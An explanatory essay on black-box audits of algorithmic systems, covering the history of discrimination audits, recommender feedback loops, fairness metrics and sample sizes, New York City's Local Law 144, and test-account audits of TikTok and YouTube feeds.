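# Black-box auditing of algorithmic systems and the modelling of user feedback

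## What a black-box audit is and what a feedback loop is

A black-box audit tests an algorithm from the outside. The auditor chooses the inputs, records the outputs and infers from them how the system behaves, without seeing the code, the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its outputs). Academics, journalists and regulators use the method on search engines, advertising systems, social media feeds and chatbots, mostly because the companies that run these systems keep their inner workings private.

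A black-box audit gives the clearest results when a system responds once to each input and nothing carries over to the next. For example, an auditor can test software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph by giving it a thousand faces and counting the errors for each group. The videos that a feed shows tonight, however, depend on what the user watched last night, and they may affect what the user wants to watch tomorrow. This cycle is a feedback loop, and an auditor who measures only the system's output sees only part of it.

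### From housing tests to algorithm audits

*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of an audit as "repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output" to infer how it works inside and what effects it may have on the world. The paper distinguishes audits from A/B tests, in which a company gives its users two versions of a product and observes how they react. An auditor studies the system, mostly without measuring users' reactions, and relies on theory to work out what the outputs mean for people. The auditor also works from outside the company, often without its consent or knowledge, and looks for a pattern across many queries because any single output could have many explanations.

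The audit method predates algorithmic systems. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how civic groups in the United States were already working with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination. The best-known early example at national scale is a government study of housing, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979). In the spring of 1977, about 300 white and 300 Black auditors visited real estate and rental agents in 40 metropolitan areas. They worked in pairs matched on sex, age, general appearance, stated income and family size. Both members of a pair asked the same agent for the same housing and filled in their report forms separately. Across 3,264 audits, the index of discrimination in housing availability was 27 percent for rentals and 15 percent for sales.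 If 27 percent of rental agents discriminate, a Black renter who visits four of them meets discrimination at least once with probability 1 − 0.73⁴, or about 72 percent.

One pair of visits proves very little. Agents volunteered more apartments to the white auditor in 42 percent of rental audits and to the Black auditor in 18 percent. The evidence is the 24-point gap, which only shows up over many pairs.

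Researchers later replaced live testers with written applications, which removed the accidental differences between two people. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés under different names in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks, as Metaxa and colleagues recount. But this method covers less of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 audits of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed the process as far as a job offer, although a good deal of further discrimination happened after the callback.

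The résumé study inspired one of the first well-known audits of an algorithm. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, had searched for her own name on Google and found an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record, which she did not. She then collected the advertisements Google showed for more than 2,000 real names. Those shown for names more common among Black people were up to 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest. Sweeney could not tell why from the advertisements alone. Advertisers might have targeted those names, or they might have supplied several versions of the text and let Google's system pick whichever drew more clicks. In the second case, which is a feedback loop, the clicking habits of the people searching would have produced the gap.

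Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, a conference paper that shares its title with the later monograph, proposed a general programme of such work on internet platforms. They expected it to be more adversarial than the housing studies. Those had estimated how common discrimination was among thousands of landlords, while an audit of a search engine is in practice an audit of one company with lawyers. They laid out five designs:

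- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Companies treat it as a trade secret, publication would help spammers, and the code alone may reveal little, because some bad behaviour appears only when a program runs on particular data.
- In a noninvasive user audit, people answer questions about their normal use of a platform or hand over records of it. Nothing disturbs the platform, but the researcher controls nothing either, so causes are hard to establish, and people misremember what they saw.
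- In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated requests and stores the results, without posing as an ordinary user. A journalist at The Atlantic counted 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix this way. The design suits description better than causal questions, since again nothing is randomised.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs impersonate users, usually through false accounts. These test accounts come closest to the matched pairs of 1977, because the researcher can make two of them differ in a single respect. They also involve deception.
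- In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, paid or volunteer humans take the place of the programs and carry out the researcher's instructions.

Sandvig and colleagues favoured the last design, largely because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seemed to put researchers who automated their access at legal risk, while a paid human was unlikely to trigger it. In 2020 a federal court ruled that online discrimination research does not violate the act. Of the five designs, only the code audit is not a black-box audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) adapted the list for regulators and added a sixth method, the API audit, which collects data through an interface that the platform provides for programs. It suggests that a regulator might ask, for example, whether a platform recommends harmful, age-inappropriate content to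 children.

### Levels of access

The usual vocabulary for what an auditor can see comes from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give definitions for AI systems:

- Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word.
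- White-box access opens the full system, including its weights, and lets the auditor retrain it.

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the system, such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that company staff may have all of this, while outside researchers typically work with queries. For the most advanced AI models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

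### How a recommender system fills a feed

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a fifteen-year-old opens an account on a short-video app and watches dance clips, jokes and recipes. One evening she lets a clip about losing weight play to the end. More weight-loss clips appear over the following weeks, and after two months they make up a large part of her feed. Her parents want to know whether the app caused this change.

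The part of the app in question is its recommender system, the algorithm that chooses and orders the items a user sees. Designs vary a great deal, but the basic cycle is simple:

1. The app logs what the user does with each clip: whether she taps on it, how many seconds she watches, whether she likes it or swipes it away.
2. It condenses these records into a number for each user and clip. The crudest version is 1 for "watched" and 0 for "did not watch". A finer one uses the share of the clip that she played.
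3. For clips she has not yet seen, it estimates that number, often from the records of people with similar histories.
4. It sorts the candidates by their estimates, shows her the top few, and logs what she does with them.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a small model of this kind, in which the third step takes two calculations. With records of 1s and 0s, the similarity between two users is the number of clips both have watched, divided by the square root of the product of their two totals. A clip's score is the summed similarity of the neighbours who watched it, divided by the summed similarity of all the neighbours.

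Suppose the teenager has watched 4 clips and the system compares her with three other users. Anna has watched 9 clips, including 3 of the teenager's 4, so their similarity is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. Beth and Carla have each watched 16 clips and share 2 with the teenager, so each has a similarity of 2/√(4 × 16) = 0.25. Anna and Beth both watched a clip about fasting, and only Carla watched a certain comedy sketch. The fasting clip scores (0.5 + 0.25)/1 = 0.75 and the sketch scores 0.25, so the fasting clip ranks first. If the teenager watches it, she becomes more similar to Anna and Beth, and the other clips they have watched move up in the next round.

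This calculation doesn't use any information about dieting, health or her age, and nobody at the company needs to have chosen weight loss as a subject for her. Commercial systems are far more elaborate, and most of them include safeguards that weaken the cycle for certain content, such as terrorist material. But they are built to base the next feed on what the user has just watched, and in most respects this makes them useful.

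### The loop with three arrows

The ranking cycle leaves out what the teenager thinks and feels. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, include this in a model with three variables: what a user engages with, what the system shows her, and what she thinks, which covers her beliefs, preferences and emotions. The variables form a causal loop in which engagement affects what the system shows, what the system shows affects what the user thinks, and what she thinks affects what she engages with next.

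Only the first arrow, from engagement to the feed, represents the algorithm, and a company can alter it fairly directly by changing the design. The other two depend on human psychology and on everything else in a person's life. If the teenager was already unhappy with her body when she came to the app, or if her friends are all dieting, the same recommender may show her a very different feed from her brother's. Creators also have a reason to make more weight-loss clips once those clips find an audience, which changes the range of videos the system can recommend.

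Stray and colleagues offer the feedback loop as a replacement for three better-known terms that, they complain, researchers keep redefining. Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001 and Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in 2011, while "rabbit hole" has been in use since the 1990s. Pariser's filter bubble is "a unique universe of information for each of us", which describes one person with a personalised feed. Axel Bruns's 2019 definition is a group of people who choose to communicate with one another to the exclusion of outsiders, which need not involve a recommender at all. A researcher could therefore confirm one and refute the other on the same platform. Studies also measure different things. One counted the time people spent on news sites opposed to their politics, and another calculated the average political slant of the videos that YouTube recommended.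 In terms of the loop, the first measured engagement and the second measured what the system showed, so there was little reason to expect their results to agree.

The loop has other advantages in their view. It makes explicit that something must change in the user's mind before there is anything to worry about, which many studies of filter bubbles assume without testing. It also raises the question of where the process stops. A feed cannot become more than 100 percent weight-loss clips, a day has limited hours, and friends, school and family keep supplying other influences. One can try to measure how far a person moves before the loop settles and how many rounds that takes. They acknowledge that the model does not cover cases such as an extremist group's fixed reading list, which can narrow someone's view of the world without responding to the reader.

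### Which study tests which arrow

Each arrow needs its own kind of evidence. For the teenager's feed, the division of labour looks like this:

| Arrow | What it would mean in her case | Study that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From engagement to the feed | Finishing weight-loss clips brings more of them | Test accounts that watch different clips, or a browser extension that adds engagement on real users' accounts |
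| From the feed to what she thinks | Seeing more of them makes her less satisfied with her body | An experiment that changes real users' feeds at random, with a questionnaire before and after |
| From what she thinks to engagement | Being less satisfied makes her likelier to finish the next one | A follow-up of the same users' viewing after the experiment has shifted their attitudes |

Black-box audits are well suited to the first row. Stray and colleagues point to bots that researchers programmed to watch unhealthy weight-loss videos and that then tended to receive more of them. This is good evidence that the first arrow is real. It doesn't show how far a real teenager's feed would shift towards such videos, because a bot keeps watching whatever its program specifies, while a teenager might get bored. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue more generally that the audit as Metaxa and colleagues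 define it suits "single-round" interactions, and reveals much less about outcomes that build up over many rounds unless the auditor also models how users choose.

The second row requires human subjects, which raises an ethical problem because no one should randomly assign adolescents to see more dieting content. Stray and colleagues, whose worked example concerns violent extremism, suggest that such an experiment could be limited to making a feed milder than it would otherwise be.

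The third row is probably the hardest. It is easy to find a correlation, since teenagers who dislike their bodies may well watch more weight-loss clips, but the clips could have caused the dislike. View counts can also mislead, because a girl whose feed contains twice as many of these clips will watch more of them even if her interest has not changed. To avoid this, Stray and colleagues propose measuring engagement as the probability that a user watches a video, given that the system has offered it and given its position in the feed.

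Results from the three rows can show a loop only if they are based on the same measures. If an audit counts clips by hashtag, an experiment grades them by how extreme the diet is, and a survey asks about general mood, their findings can't be combined. The evidence on recommenders was in roughly this state when Stray and colleagues reviewed it in 2023. They judged that each of the three arrows likely exists in some form, though the effects may be small and vary with context. They knew of no study that had measured all three together on a real platform.

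## Changing one input and comparing the outputs

A hiring filter that labels each résumé "interview" or "reject" has no feedback loop, so earlier résumés don't affect how it labels later ones. An auditor can submit a résumé, change one word, submit it again and attribute any difference in the label to that word. The same test works on a chatbot's reply to the first message of a new conversation, as long as the chatbot keeps no memory of earlier conversations.

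Human recruiters are much harder to test this way than programs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring, have them rate applications, and trust them not to behave better than usual. An auditor can query a program as often as needed, and unless the company has arranged otherwise, the program produces the same outputs for the auditor as for real applicants.

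### Building the matched inputs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring filter treats applicants differently by race. The test follows the résumé study of 2004, with the filter in place of the employers:

1. The auditor chooses the attribute and a way to signal it. Résumés rarely state race, so the signal is usually a name. Names also suggest age and social class, which is a reason to use several for each group.
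2. The auditor collects résumés like those the filter normally receives, makes two copies of each and changes only the name.
3. The auditor submits all the copies in random order, so that a software update halfway through affects both groups equally. If the system's answers vary by chance, as a chatbot's do, each copy goes in several times.
4. The auditor counts the interviews in each group, and also the pairs in which the two copies received different answers.
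5. A statistical test then shows whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the difference.

An audit can miss bias if it leaves out borderline cases. A filter might pass every excellent résumé and reject every hopeless one regardless of the name, but favour one group when the résumé is borderline. An auditor who submits only excellent résumés would find no difference between names.

### Measuring the gap

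There are two common ways to express the result. The demographic parity gap, also called the statistical parity difference, is the difference between two groups' selection rates:

gap = |P(selected | group A) − P(selected | group B)|

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The table shows both applied to two invented filters.

| Filter | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Parity gap | Impact ratio for B |
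| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 3 points | 0.70 |
| Lenient | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 3 points | 0.94 |

The gap is the same in both rows, but only the strict filter fails the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. The strict filter rejects 90 percent of group A and 93 percent of group B, so the ratio of rejection rates is 0.97.

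A third measure, equal opportunity, compares selection rates only among people who merit a positive answer, such as applicants who would do the job well. To use it, the auditor has to know who those people are, which is usually impossible for applicants the employer never hired.

### Matched inputs and group averages

The figures in the table could come from matched résumés that differ only in the name, or from a company's records of real applicants. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the conclusions differ.

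If a hiring filter ignores names but rejects anyone with an employment break of more than a year, an auditor who swaps male and female names on matched résumés will find no difference in outcomes. Among real applicants, the filter may well select fewer women, because more women than men have taken time off to raise children. Comparing group averages reveals this difference. Lawyers call it disparate impact, and it may be unlawful even if nobody intended it.

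A filter might deduct points for a female name at a company where the women who apply are better qualified than the men. The two effects could cancel out, leaving equal selection rates and an impact ratio of 1, and only the matched test would reveal that the filter penalises women.

A difference in outputs between matched inputs is good evidence that the system responds to the attribute itself, or to something else the signal conveys. It does not measure how real applicants fare. Group averages do, but they do not show whether a difference is caused by the filter, the applicant pool or a legitimate requirement of the job. Auditors who can use both methods should, but many can use only one, because matched testing requires permission to query the system and group averages require the company's data.

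### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat the decision at the end of an audit as a hypothesis test. They write the legal requirement as a function g of the algorithm f and call the algorithm compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. For a rule that allows a parity gap of up to η, the function is

g(f) = |P(selected | group A) − P(selected | group B)| − η

If the law tolerates a gap of 2 points and the filter's true gap is 3, then g(f) is 1 point and the filter is in breach. But the auditor sees only a sample of answers, not the true gap. The auditor starts with the null hypothesis that the filter complies and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough.

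An auditor can wrongly flag a compliant system, which is a false alarm, or clear one that is in breach, which is a miss. By convention, researchers limit the probability of a false alarm, called the significance level, to 5 percent. They often aim for 80 percent power, meaning that they would catch a breach of a given size four times in five.

Cen and Alur's main point is that the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes compliance bears the burden of proof, and the company gains nothing by handing over data that might help prove a breach. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company has to supply enough evidence to overturn the presumption, so it has good reason to cooperate. The statistics work with either presumption. The choice between them is political, and I expect companies and regulators to disagree about it.

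When the evidence is weak, the outcome of an audit depends on whether the auditor starts by presuming equal rates or bias. Gerchick and colleagues illustrate the impact ratio with a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.8, exactly at the threshold, and the gap is 10 points. With samples this small, however, a tool that advances men and women at equal rates would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. The result therefore gives an auditor too little evidence to reject either presumption.

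Testing for many things at once also raises the chance of a false alarm, which Cen and Alur mention as a limitation of their framework. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair system, each at the 5 percent level, will raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

### How many queries a test needs

For two separate groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of queries per group is

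n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance and 0.84 to 80 percent power. For the strict filter, with rates of 10 and 7 percent, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0651) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 queries per group and 2,700 in total. The squared difference in the denominator makes small gaps expensive. To tell 10 percent from 8.5 percent, half the original gap, the auditor needs about 5,850 queries per group.

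Matched inputs can require far fewer queries than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the two groups contain unrelated people. Suppose that a filter always gives the same answer to the same résumé, and that changing the name loses 3 percent of applicants their interview and never gains anyone one. Only the pairs with different answers show which name the filter favours. If each of these pairs were equally likely to favour either name, six of them would all favour the same one only 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent, of the time. The auditor needs about 265 pairs, or 530 queries instead of 2,700, for an 80 percent chance of finding six. The reduction is smaller if the system's answers vary at random, or if the name helps some applicants and hurts others.

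### Stopping early and choosing queries

The formula also requires the auditor to guess the size of the gap in advance. A sequential test avoids this by letting the auditor check the evidence after every query and stop once it is strong enough. Repeating the ordinary test after every query doesn't work, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, and with enough repeats even a fair system will eventually fail.

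*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compares how well two pairs of selection rates explain the answers so far. The first is the best-fitting pair whose gap exceeds the legal tolerance, and the second is the best-fitting pair whose gap does not. The auditor stops and reports a violation if the answers are 16 times as likely under the first pair as under the second, or compliance if they are nearly five times as likely under the second as under the first. Otherwise the auditor sends another query, up to a limit of 4,000.

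They tried this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, comparing men with women and allowing a gap of 5 points:

- On the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, one model had a gap of 17 points. The test needed 191 queries on average and reached the right answer in all 20 runs.
- On census survey data from California, the corresponding model had a gap of 9 points. The test needed 2,349 queries on average. It was right in 15 runs and reached no conclusion in the other five.
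- For equal opportunity on the Adult dataset, where the gap was about 7.5 points, only four runs found the violation and 16 were inconclusive. A fixed test on all 3,362 available cases was right every time.

The comparison between 191 and 4,000 queries somewhat overstates the method's advantage. An auditor who knew beforehand that the gap was 17 points could have planned a fixed test with a few hundred queries. The method's real benefit is that the auditor doesn't need to know the size of the gap in advance. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat their stopping thresholds as practical settings and do not claim that they guarantee particular error rates.

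Another way to save queries is to choose them well. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, do this for systems that give scores. Their measure isn't the parity gap. For a hate speech detector, they take the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, and they compare this probability between comments about different groups. The method, called BAFA, works in rounds:

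1. The auditor queries the system on a small starting set.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far. Subject to that constraint, one model makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie somewhere between the two.
3. The auditor queries the system on the texts where the two models disagree most, then trains them again. The range narrows with each round.

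One experiment used a hate speech detector deliberately trained to be biased and a pool of about 50,000 comments. BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while random sampling with fixed shares from each group needed 5,956. In the other experiment, GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and the audit compared men with women. BAFA needed 340 queries, while random sampling needed 1,748.

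The second result is probably the better guide to practice, because the system was commercial and nobody had planted the bias. The advantage there was smaller, and it nearly disappeared when an error of 0.05 was acceptable (148 queries against 212). BAFA did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. It also needs a pool of texts with known groups and correct answers, and repeated training on graphics processors, which some independent auditors will find harder to afford than the queries. The calculated range is not guaranteed to contain the true gap, which fell outside it more often with GPT-4.1-mini than with the hate speech detector.

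Hartmann and colleagues would prefer auditors to report such a range instead of a pass or fail. A regulator could still reach a verdict, for example by finding a breach only if the whole range lies above the legal limit.

### When the auditor has to rely on supplied data

Many auditors can't query the system and have to work with whatever records the company or agency releases, often after it has removed or altered details to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much incomplete or altered data affects an audit. They trained models on two public datasets, one on reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and one on public health insurance among 221,702 people in New York State. They calculated the gaps between racial groups on intact audit data, then degraded the data in several ways and recalculated the gaps.

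Estimates from aggregated data remained reliable despite added noise when the audit covered enough people. The auditor receives only a table for each group, with counts of the model's right and wrong predictions, and the agency adds random noise to every count. In this technique, called differential privacy, a parameter ε sets the noise, which averages 1/ε people per count. With more than 5,000 people in the audit, the estimates were reliable even at ε = 0.05, or noise of about 20 people. With 1,000 people, the noise had to be about ten times smaller. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relied on aggregated tables alone when it examined an algorithm that looked for fraud in childcare benefits, and the results served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

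Individual records caused more trouble:

- Small samples sometimes reversed the finding. When the true gap was 7 points to the disadvantage of Black people on parole, more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, pointed to a disadvantage for white people.
- Missing columns hid disparities. If the auditor ran the model on records that lacked an important predictor, large gaps shrank towards zero.
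- Gaps in one group's records distorted the estimates. With only 1 percent of key values missing for the disadvantaged group, 72 percent of estimates stayed within the range that the complete data gave.
- Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the real records, was the worst. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested equal treatment whatever the truth was. The other three consistently understated the disparities.

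The last result is the most worrying, because synthetic data looks complete and an auditor would have no obvious reason to distrust it. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness audits. They created their high-disparity cases by reassigning people between racial groups, so the exact error rates may not apply to real systems.

### Local Law 144

New York City has required audits of this general type since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. An independent auditor must examine each tool every year and calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no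 minimum impact ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 satisfies it as long as the employer publishes the figure.

The city's rules call for historical data from the tool's actual use. Auditors may use test data, which could include matched résumés, only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 75 percent of the reports used historical data. These reports compare group averages, so they can't show whether a tool responds to race or sex itself.

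Cen and Alur find the phrase "statistically significant" troubling because the rules don't specify the null hypothesis. A test can reject a presumption of compliance but can't confirm it. An auditor who followed the rule literally would keep collecting data on a fair tool until it looked unfair.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which can miss differences among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20 applicants, no woman gets an interview. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither this measure nor the city's earlier proposal to compare average scores can reliably detect bias.

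Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits because the city keeps no central list. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Some of the test data was close to meaningless, and at least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an audit on an employer's website may contain little or no information about that employer's own hiring.

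The most common defect was missing information. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law excludes those people from the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much their exclusion could affect the results. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x). In their example of 40 women selected out of 100, adding 20 unknown applicants would put the rate between 33 and 50 percent, and the impact ratio between 0.67 and 1. Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70 percent of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

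Compliance is hard to judge because employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a human judgement. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it has nothing to audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 percent of them use software to track applicants. They cite other researchers' term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit may mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law never applied.

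The city has done little to find out which. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department.

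The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and a division for data analysis. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* warned the law firm's clients to expect tougher enforcement and advised them to list the automated hiring tools they use.

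## Test accounts on systems that adapt to their users

The matched test of a hiring filter can't be applied directly to a personalised feed. The feed adapts to whatever an account watches, so an auditor can never run the same test on the same account twice. Auditors instead give several test accounts different profiles or habits and compare what the platform shows each one.

### Creating, training, validating and measuring

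Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, wanted to know whether left-leaning and right-leaning users see different comments under the same TikTok video. Their study went through the four usual phases:

1. They created 25 accounts posing as users aged 22 to 25. Ten would become left-leaning and ten right-leaning. The other five stayed untrained, to show what TikTok gives a user it knows nothing about.
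2. They trained the 20 partisan accounts. Every day for three days, each account searched for five channels on its own side, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watched ten videos from each.
3. They validated the training by checking what TikTok now recommended. An account passed if more than 35 percent of its recommendations were political and its own side outnumbered the other. Seventeen passed, four of them only after extra days of training.
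4. They measured by sending the 17 accounts and the five untrained ones to 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election, where each account recorded the first 50 comments in order.

Validation protects against a false negative. In a pilot, accounts that only watched partisan videos did not develop a clearly political feed. If Yan and Wu had used those accounts for the main measurements, they might well have found no difference between left and right, only because TikTok had not inferred the accounts' politics. In the main study, the left-leaning accounts received 45 percent left-leaning videos and 5 percent right-leaning ones, and the right-leaning accounts received 41 percent right-leaning and 6 percent left-leaning. Dropping the three accounts that failed validation narrows the result to users whose politics TikTok has inferred, rather than everyone who holds those politics.

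Checking the feed can also change it, because TikTok plays videos automatically and this adds to the account's viewing history. Yan and Wu avoided this by requesting the list of recommended videos from TikTok's servers and closing the session before anything played. They then watched the videos in a separate browser to label them.

To analyse the comments, they took each video in turn and ranked all pairs of accounts by how much their comment lists differed. They then calculated

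R = (r̄_B − r̄_W) / (N(N − 1)/4)

where r̄_B is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r̄_W is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts. R is 1 if every mixed pair differs more than every same-group pair, and about 0 if the grouping makes no difference.

TikTok showed both accounts in a pair almost the same comments. On average, fewer than 8 percent of the top-ten comments shown to either account appeared for only one of them. The order varied more, and R for the order exceeded 0.25 on over a quarter of the videos. TikTok seems to personalise the order of comments on some videos, but not which comments appear.

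### Sources of noise

Two accounts with identical histories will still see somewhat different feeds. Each of the main causes has its own control:

- Random ranking. Recommenders vary their output partly by chance. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, measured this by running two accounts that did exactly the same thing, watching 250 videos in each of four sessions. Any difference between their feeds was noise, and a factor such as location mattered only if it separated a pair of accounts by more than that. Yan and Wu's same-group pairs do the same job.
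- Carry-over. Traces of one test can affect the next. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, used each of their YouTube accounts only once, in an isolated browser.
- Location. Platforms infer it from the internet address. Mosnar and colleagues set it with proxy servers, which pass traffic through another country. Escher and colleagues put their machines in Kyrgyzstan, the country they were studying.
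- Time. The supply of videos changes by the hour, so accounts that an auditor wants to compare should run simultaneously.
- Platform changes. Companies keep altering their algorithms, and the only control is to repeat the study.

Carry-over can also come from outside the platform. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, had test accounts read articles on other websites and then return to YouTube. The recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims, but only in a browser that allowed tracking. The result is preliminary and the shift was tiny (0.0134 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1), but an auditor who reuses a browser may still be adding signals unknowingly.

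Repeat audits have not always reproduced the original findings. In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok quickly sent the newspaper's automated accounts down "rabbit holes", including one that received a stream of depressing videos after less than 30 minutes. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months redoing two older TikTok audits. One of these, by Boeker and Urman, had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but when it was repeated in early 2025, the strongest factor was how long an account watched videos.

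TikTok may have changed in the meantime, but the test accounts were also a problem. Mosnar and colleagues requested TikTok's records of their accounts under European data protection law, and the records suggested that the recommender may have disregarded likes and follows in some scenarios. Following did not seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary users. Mosnar and colleagues also found that measuring the same feeds differently could produce completely different findings.

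### What Kyrgyz children see on YouTube

Escher and colleagues designed their audit around families in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, who worried that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. In one experiment they opened YouTube's homepage simultaneously in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian, 232 times in each place. New users in Bishkek received Russian and Kyrgyz videos about equally often, and the proportions in Kochkor did not differ significantly.

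In another experiment, each account watched ten videos of one type and then browsed for eight steps, at each step either choosing a recommendation or returning to the homepage. The recommendations stayed mostly Russian after ten Russian children's videos and mostly Kyrgyz after ten Kyrgyz videos for adults. But after ten Kyrgyz children's videos, the Kyrgyz recommendations dwindled, and by the eighth step YouTube was recommending more English videos than Kyrgyz ones.

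This supports the parents' suspicion that YouTube does not sustain a child's interest in Kyrgyz videos. It is weaker evidence about how quickly YouTube would stop showing them to a real child, because the accounts browsed at random. A child who kept picking Kyrgyz cartoons would have kept signalling that preference to YouTube, while one who preferred Russian cartoons would have stopped getting Kyrgyz ones sooner. The result depends on the behaviour policy, the rule for how the account responds to what it is shown.

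### Real users in place of test accounts

An auditor can study real users instead of inventing a policy for how a test account behaves. European data protection law entitles users to a copy of the data that a platform holds about them, and researchers can ask users to donate their copies. Donated records show what people watched, usually on a phone, over months or years, whereas most test accounts run in a desktop browser for a few days.

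Yan and Wu cite a study of 347 TikTok users in which likes and follows were associated with narrower feeds. But people who like and follow more may already have narrower interests, and donated records alone cannot rule this out. Volunteers may also be unusual. One researcher told AlgorithmWatch that only keen enthusiasts would install a browser plug-in that records their feed. Auditors can gain some control by having a test account replay a real person's history.

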